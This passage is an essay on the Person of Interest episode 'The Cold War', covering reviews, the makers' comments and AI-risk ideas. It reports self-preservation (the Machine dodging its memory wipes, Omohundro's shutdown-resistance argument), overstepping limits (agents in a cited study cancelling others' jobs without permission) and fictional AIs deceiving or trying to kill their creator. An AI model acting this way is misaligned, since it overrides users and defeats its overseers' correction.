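The ability to make firm promises is also the ability to make firm threats. Hammond and colleagues give an example from the real Cold War, the Soviet Dead Hand system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. The Machine has no such weapon at the meeting. If it could have destroyed Samaritan along with itself, the conversation would have gone differently, as it does when Finch gets his virus.

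The survey also treats unwanted cooperation between AIs as a danger and calls it collusion, which usually means a secret arrangement at somebody else's expense. Fearon's model counts only the interests of the two sides, but most of what Samaritan and the Machine could divide belongs to people who have no part in the negotiation and don't know it is happening. A deal that gave Samaritan 90 percent of the world would be a success by the arithmetic above and a disaster for nearly everyone in it. The proposal to fix humanity together, which one viewer found scarier than Samaritan's threats, would count as an invitation to collude. New Yorkers were probably better off with the impasse, at least until the stock market crisis began.

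### After New Rochelle

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later research concluded high-speed trading algorithms didn't start the fall. But the algorithms are widely thought to have contributed to it, without anyone intending a crash. Samaritan's crash is deliberate, and in "If-Then-Else" Finch's team goes to the Stock Exchange to stop it. Shaw holds off Samaritan's agents so that the others can escape, and the agents shoot and capture her.

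Samaritan then tries its New York method on the government, a show of force followed by a request for a meeting. Gabriel walks into the office of the White House chief of staff and asks to see the president. When the man rolls his eyes, Gabriel tells him where the market and his own portfolio will close that day, and both close where he predicted, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI*. Meanwhile, Control demands to see a suspect's hard drive, and Samaritan's representative stops giving her intelligence until she gives up. The government let its other source of warnings go when it adopted Samaritan, so it has no alternative when the terms get worse.

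The Machine eventually gives a different answer to the question about its agents. Late in the season, when Greer is holding Finch and Root prisoner, the Machine reveals its location to save them. It survives the attack that follows only by compressing itself into a briefcase.

In the last season, one of Samaritan's operatives shoots Root while she is getting Finch to safety. Shortly before, she had told Finch that people are information and never entirely disappear. Finch is at a police station when the phone rings and he hears Root's voice. Root is dead, and the caller is the Machine, which now uses her voice after she spent years speaking for it.

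Her death persuades Finch to give up the limits he had placed on himself and on the Machine. He turns down Greer's offer of joint rule and, with the Machine's encouragement, releases the virus, although it will kill the Machine too. Samaritan escapes to a satellite. Reese dies sending a copy of the Machine up after it, and the copy wins easily, thanks to an upgrade that TV Tropes credits to Root. Samaritan had won every simulation the team ran between small copies of the two AIs earlier that season.

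A week later the surviving copy downloads itself into the computers in the empty subway station. Shaw is out walking the team's dog when a payphone rings beside her, and she answers.

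## How reviewers and writers on AI have used the episode

Critics reviewed "The Cold War" in December 2014, before they knew what Samaritan's attack on the stock market would lead to, and most enjoyed the suspense. The A.V. Club gave the episode an A and advised aspiring television writers to take it apart and study its pacing. Matt Fowler of IGN gave it 8.6 out of 10, although he felt it left viewers hanging.

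Opinions differed on the conversation in New Rochelle. The A.V. Club admired how much the direction conveyed visually, and thought the exchange worked as a character study even though neither AI is a typical character. Oshiro, who reached the episode in 2017, called the meeting the episode's best and most electrifying sequence. Doux Reviews thought it fell a little flat, partly because the boy wasn't creepy enough, and one viewer on MetaFilter wondered how the actors had kept straight faces.

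The more serious complaint is about what Samaritan says. Gizmodo noted that Samaritan, like most villains bent on world domination in classic science fiction, thinks people are greedy and destructive and need a firm hand. A viewer on the DVD Talk forum called it "moustache-twirling dialogue". A Doux Reviews reader found Samaritan's motives "altogether too human" and would have preferred an AI that subdued humanity so that people would build it a spaceship to leave in.

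Another MetaFilter viewer defended the bluster as a sign of Samaritan's youth, since it has only ever dealt with people by manipulating them and doesn't know how to talk to an equal. That's reasonable, but an AI that can run New York for a day could presumably have worked out that threats wouldn't impress the Machine. The A.V. Club defends the episode better by treating the two days of intimidation and manipulation, rather than the speech, as Samaritan's real argument. Viewers who rolled their eyes at "I will destroy you" had already seen those two days.

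Two reviewers connected the leaks of private information to the Sony Pictures hack a few weeks earlier, in which hackers stole and published internal documents. Gizmodo concluded that the AIs are gods because they have access to everything people try to hide. The A.V. Club was also reminded of the theft of young women's private photos. Neither crime required a superintelligence, which makes the leaks the easiest part of Samaritan's attack to believe.

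Doux Reviews found the scale of the plot hard to accept and asked why Samaritan bothers with abusive husbands when it could start a nuclear war. A reader answered that the husband was probably barely an afterthought for an AI with agents all over the world. Samaritan also has a reason to avoid nuclear war, since it tells the Machine that they both need living people for information.

### What the makers had in mind

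Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Jonathan Nolan, explained the idea behind Samaritan before season 4 began. Dave Maass's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb* reports that Plageman compared the race to build AI with the Manhattan Project, except that young Silicon Valley billionaires were now competing alongside governments. Finch had built an AI that he believed was sympathetic to people, and Plageman wanted to know what would happen if somebody else built one without trying to make it sympathetic.

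Four weeks after "The Cold War", the two men described the result in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, whose title refers to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Plageman said nobody knows whether an AI will have a sense of morality, so they had created one AI that has it and one that may have none at all, and put the second in control.

The interview is mostly about the series, but Plageman also commented on what Samaritan does in this episode. He said the Machine might be able to crash the stock market or eliminate crime for a day too, but that Finch hadn't originally coded it for such things and it "might think better of it". If so, the two AIs differ less in power than in what they are willing to do with it. Plageman was most interested in how far the Machine would have to go to survive.

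Nolan expected many AIs to appear rather than one. He said that "when life appeared on Earth, it wasn't one thing", whereas people talk about the Singularity, the moment when AI outgrows human control, as if it had to be a single event. The comparison may count against his view. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so if life started more than once, the other lines seem to have died out.

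Nolan allowed for something like that in the story. Asked about future AIs, he said Samaritan might be very interested in "strangling its rivals in the cradle. Or cultivating them." Gizmodo observed that Samaritan had already tried to build a rapport with the Machine before deciding to obliterate it. "Rapport" seems too generous a word, since Samaritan obtained their meeting by getting seven people killed.

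By 2016 the show's makers were defending Samaritan a little. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest*, an interviewer asked whether viewers would have sided with Samaritan if the show had followed its team from the start. Nolan said he likes villains who have a point of view and a plan. He said Samaritan's employees believe in it, just as people at Facebook don't believe they work for "the company that will destroy the world", though he added that they do work for such a company.

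The series gives one of those believers a better case than Gabriel's, since a wish for order is much easier to sympathize with than a god's demand for worship. Abigail Nussbaum, in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, describes Claire Mahoney, a young woman who lost her parents in a senseless accident and wants the world to have some order. Samaritan recruits her through an online treasure hunt. She later tells Finch that Samaritan could do tremendous good by arranging human affairs for people's benefit, though with some collateral damage.

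### One AI or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* five months before "The Cold War" aired. The blog Cathy Leaves used the book in 2016 to explain the series as a whole, because Bostrom describes how hard it would be to write down human values precisely enough for a very capable AI to follow them, which Finch has spent years trying to do.

Bostrom also asks how many such AIs there would be. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world government, as long as nobody can challenge it. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs or their owners share power or compete for it.

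Which of these happens depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability in a few days, a competitor only months behind will probably be too late, and the leader may be able to take control of the world. If the same change takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

In season 4 the world has two superintelligences, so it is multipolar for now, but Samaritan wants to be a singleton. Oddly, the Machine came first, and it might have used its lead of several years to prevent Samaritan from ever coming online. Bostrom considers a similar case, the years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them to take over the world. He thinks an AI would have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold a country back. The Machine is an exception because Finch gave it doubts,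 and because when it wanted a congressman dead, it left the decision to people, and they said no.

Plageman said that the second-to-last episode depicts a world in which Finch never built the Machine and Samaritan has no rival. In the finale only a copy of the Machine survives, but it isn't a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it leaves human governments to make their own decisions. Nussbaum found this ending too neat, since a world that has changed this much can't go back to what it was. The ending also fits poorly with Nolan's prediction, because nothing in the finale stops somebody from building another Samaritan.

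Some recent evidence bears on whether one AI in charge does better than several. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave groups of simulated users something to share, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In some runs a single AI agent acted for everyone, and in others each user had their own agent. The single agent produced better results for the group in all four settings. In the computing task, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, while teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. Large teams also suffered from inaction. When sixteen agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 worked together, only about 10 percent of them ever did anything.

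Samaritan could cite these results as evidence that people need structure, but the single agent was trying to serve everybody's requests, which Samaritan doesn't intend to do, and the teams improved without a ruler. In the computing task, Claude teams did better when the researchers added an agent that could only give advice. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3.

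The same experiment produced a small version of the argument in New Rochelle. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall. Paliskara and colleagues still counted it as undesirable, because users don't want somebody else's agent to cancel their work, even if the overall score rises.

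### AI researchers and the series

The show's makers had been talking to AI researchers before they wrote the meeting between the two AIs. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Steve Omohundro (2014) announced that he had recorded a discussion about the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for the season 3 DVD. He praised the show for exploring what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict with one another. He posted this in October, two months before "The Cold War", so he was writing about the series, not this episode.

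Omohundro is known for arguing in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal will resist being turned off unless it is designed carefully, because staying in existence helps it achieve the goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win any games if you turn it off, so it will resist even though nobody programmed it to value its own life. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself and acquire resources.

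The Machine behaves much as he predicted. Finch programmed it to delete its memories every night, and it got around this by setting up a company whose employees typed them back in from printouts. But if survival is only a means to an end, an AI should give it up when the end requires it. The Machine does this in the finale, when it encourages Finch to release a virus that will kill it. In the episode after "The Cold War", Finch teaches the Machine to play chess and then tells it that anyone who sees the world as a chess game "deserves to lose".

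Members of the forum LessWrong, many of whom worry about AI risk, noticed the series in May 2014, shortly after Nolan told an interviewer he was "pretty confident" that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a human, would emerge within ten years. One member was pleased that the makers took this seriously, but noted that they were still telling a story about privacy rather than about what might happen once AI could do research and run industry without people. "The Cold War", which aired seven months later, moves on from privacy but gives the AIs a reason to keep humans around, whereas the member was worried about an AI that could manage without them.

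The science fiction novelist Peter Watts wrote the most enthusiastic account of the show's AI on his blog in April 2015. He had given up on the series after a month because he found it formulaic, but returned when people he respected kept recommending it. He called it perhaps the most consistently well-thought-out treatment of artificial intelligence he had ever seen, and praised it because it "doesn't pretend that smart equals human".

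Watts was praising the series as a whole and doesn't mention this episode, which is harder than most to fit to his praise. The show won him over early in season 2, when the Machine speaks to Reese over a pay phone in single words cut from different people's voices. He had been dreading a talking computer like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In New Rochelle, both AIs talk in complete sentences about gods and destiny, and Samaritan boasts. Viewers who found it too human were objecting to what Watts thought the show had avoided.

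Nolan discussed these connections again in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). He said people talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he has made. He credited its technical accuracy to his writers and to people he had sought out, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Semafor said his ten-year forecast now seemed "about right".

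By Nolan's account, AI researchers influenced *Person of Interest* more than the show influenced them. He says some of them do borrow from his later series *Westworld*, where robots become conscious by recovering memories that their owners had tried to erase. Renewed interest in the earlier show has also been limited; in January 2026, a columnist for the magazine Le Regard Libre recommended it as a series that had "fallen somewhat into oblivion".

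At least one AI research paper has drawn on *Person of Interest*. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) included it among 824 works used to generate ethical dilemmas for language models. People judged the possible answers to a sample of 51 questions. The fictional AIs had acted as people wanted only 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent for a real model, and 95.8 percent when the model also had a list of rules drawn from the stories. The difference partly reflects the fact that writers need machines to misbehave. The researchers relied on a language model's memory of each plot, which was sometimes wrong, so the benchmark may not reproduce the show's dilemmas accurately.

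### Who writes about the episode itself

No AI research paper seems to discuss "The Cold War" by name, and neither does any essay on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people write about AI risk. The LessWrong post *TV's "Elementary" Tackles Friendly AI and X-Risk* does discuss an episode of another CBS series, in which Sherlock Holmes investigates whether an AI murdered its creator. That episode includes an argument specific to AI, that a machine with a reward button might want to kill everyone and have another machine push the button. Samaritan's argument is hundreds of years old and would work almost as well for a human dictator, which may be why it interested LessWrong's members less.

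Scholars mostly treat the series as a story about surveillance. Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, read it as a cautionary tale about what the national security state could become. Trapero-Llobera (2020), in *Tales from the cyborg society*, discusses Samaritan's appearance as a child as part of a wider argument that constant observation leads to totalitarian rule.

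MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* is more critical, arguing that both AIs seek to govern humanity and that the last season makes automated security look kind by giving the Machine a woman's face and sentimental speeches. The school scene already does some of this. Both AIs watch everyone, but the Machine speaks through Amy Acker, whom the A.V. Club reviewer named the best thing in the episode, while Samaritan speaks through a boy who threatens to destroy her.

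Nussbaum adds that the show never questions whether the Machine was needed. It assumes that terrorists would have attacked the United States repeatedly without the Machine, which weakens the show's criticism of surveillance. Finch's figure of 54 attacks stopped is the one the National Security Agency gave for its real programs in 2013, and senators soon challenged the agency's claim.

Catholic World Report's *Who watches the watchers?* (2016) treats respect for human freedom as the central conflict between the two AIs, and says that in the series nobody can be protected against their wishes. This fairly describes what the Machine tells Samaritan, but "The Cold War" opens with Finch's team keeping Shaw in handcuffs to protect her against her wishes.

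Few writers discuss the episode. The clearest exception is an essay in Law & Liberty, which names it and uses the conversation between Root and Gabriel to show how differently the two AIs regard people. The essay quotes the investor Nate Fischer's question, "who will catechize the bots?", and concludes that an AI's morality depends a great deal on the morality of its creators.

The series supports Fischer's question better than it supports the conclusion. Flashbacks in another season 4 episode show that Finch made more than forty earlier versions of the Machine, and each tried to deceive or kill him within hours of coming online. His morals were presumably the same each time. According to Nussbaum, he finally succeeded by teaching the Machine to care about the people it watched.
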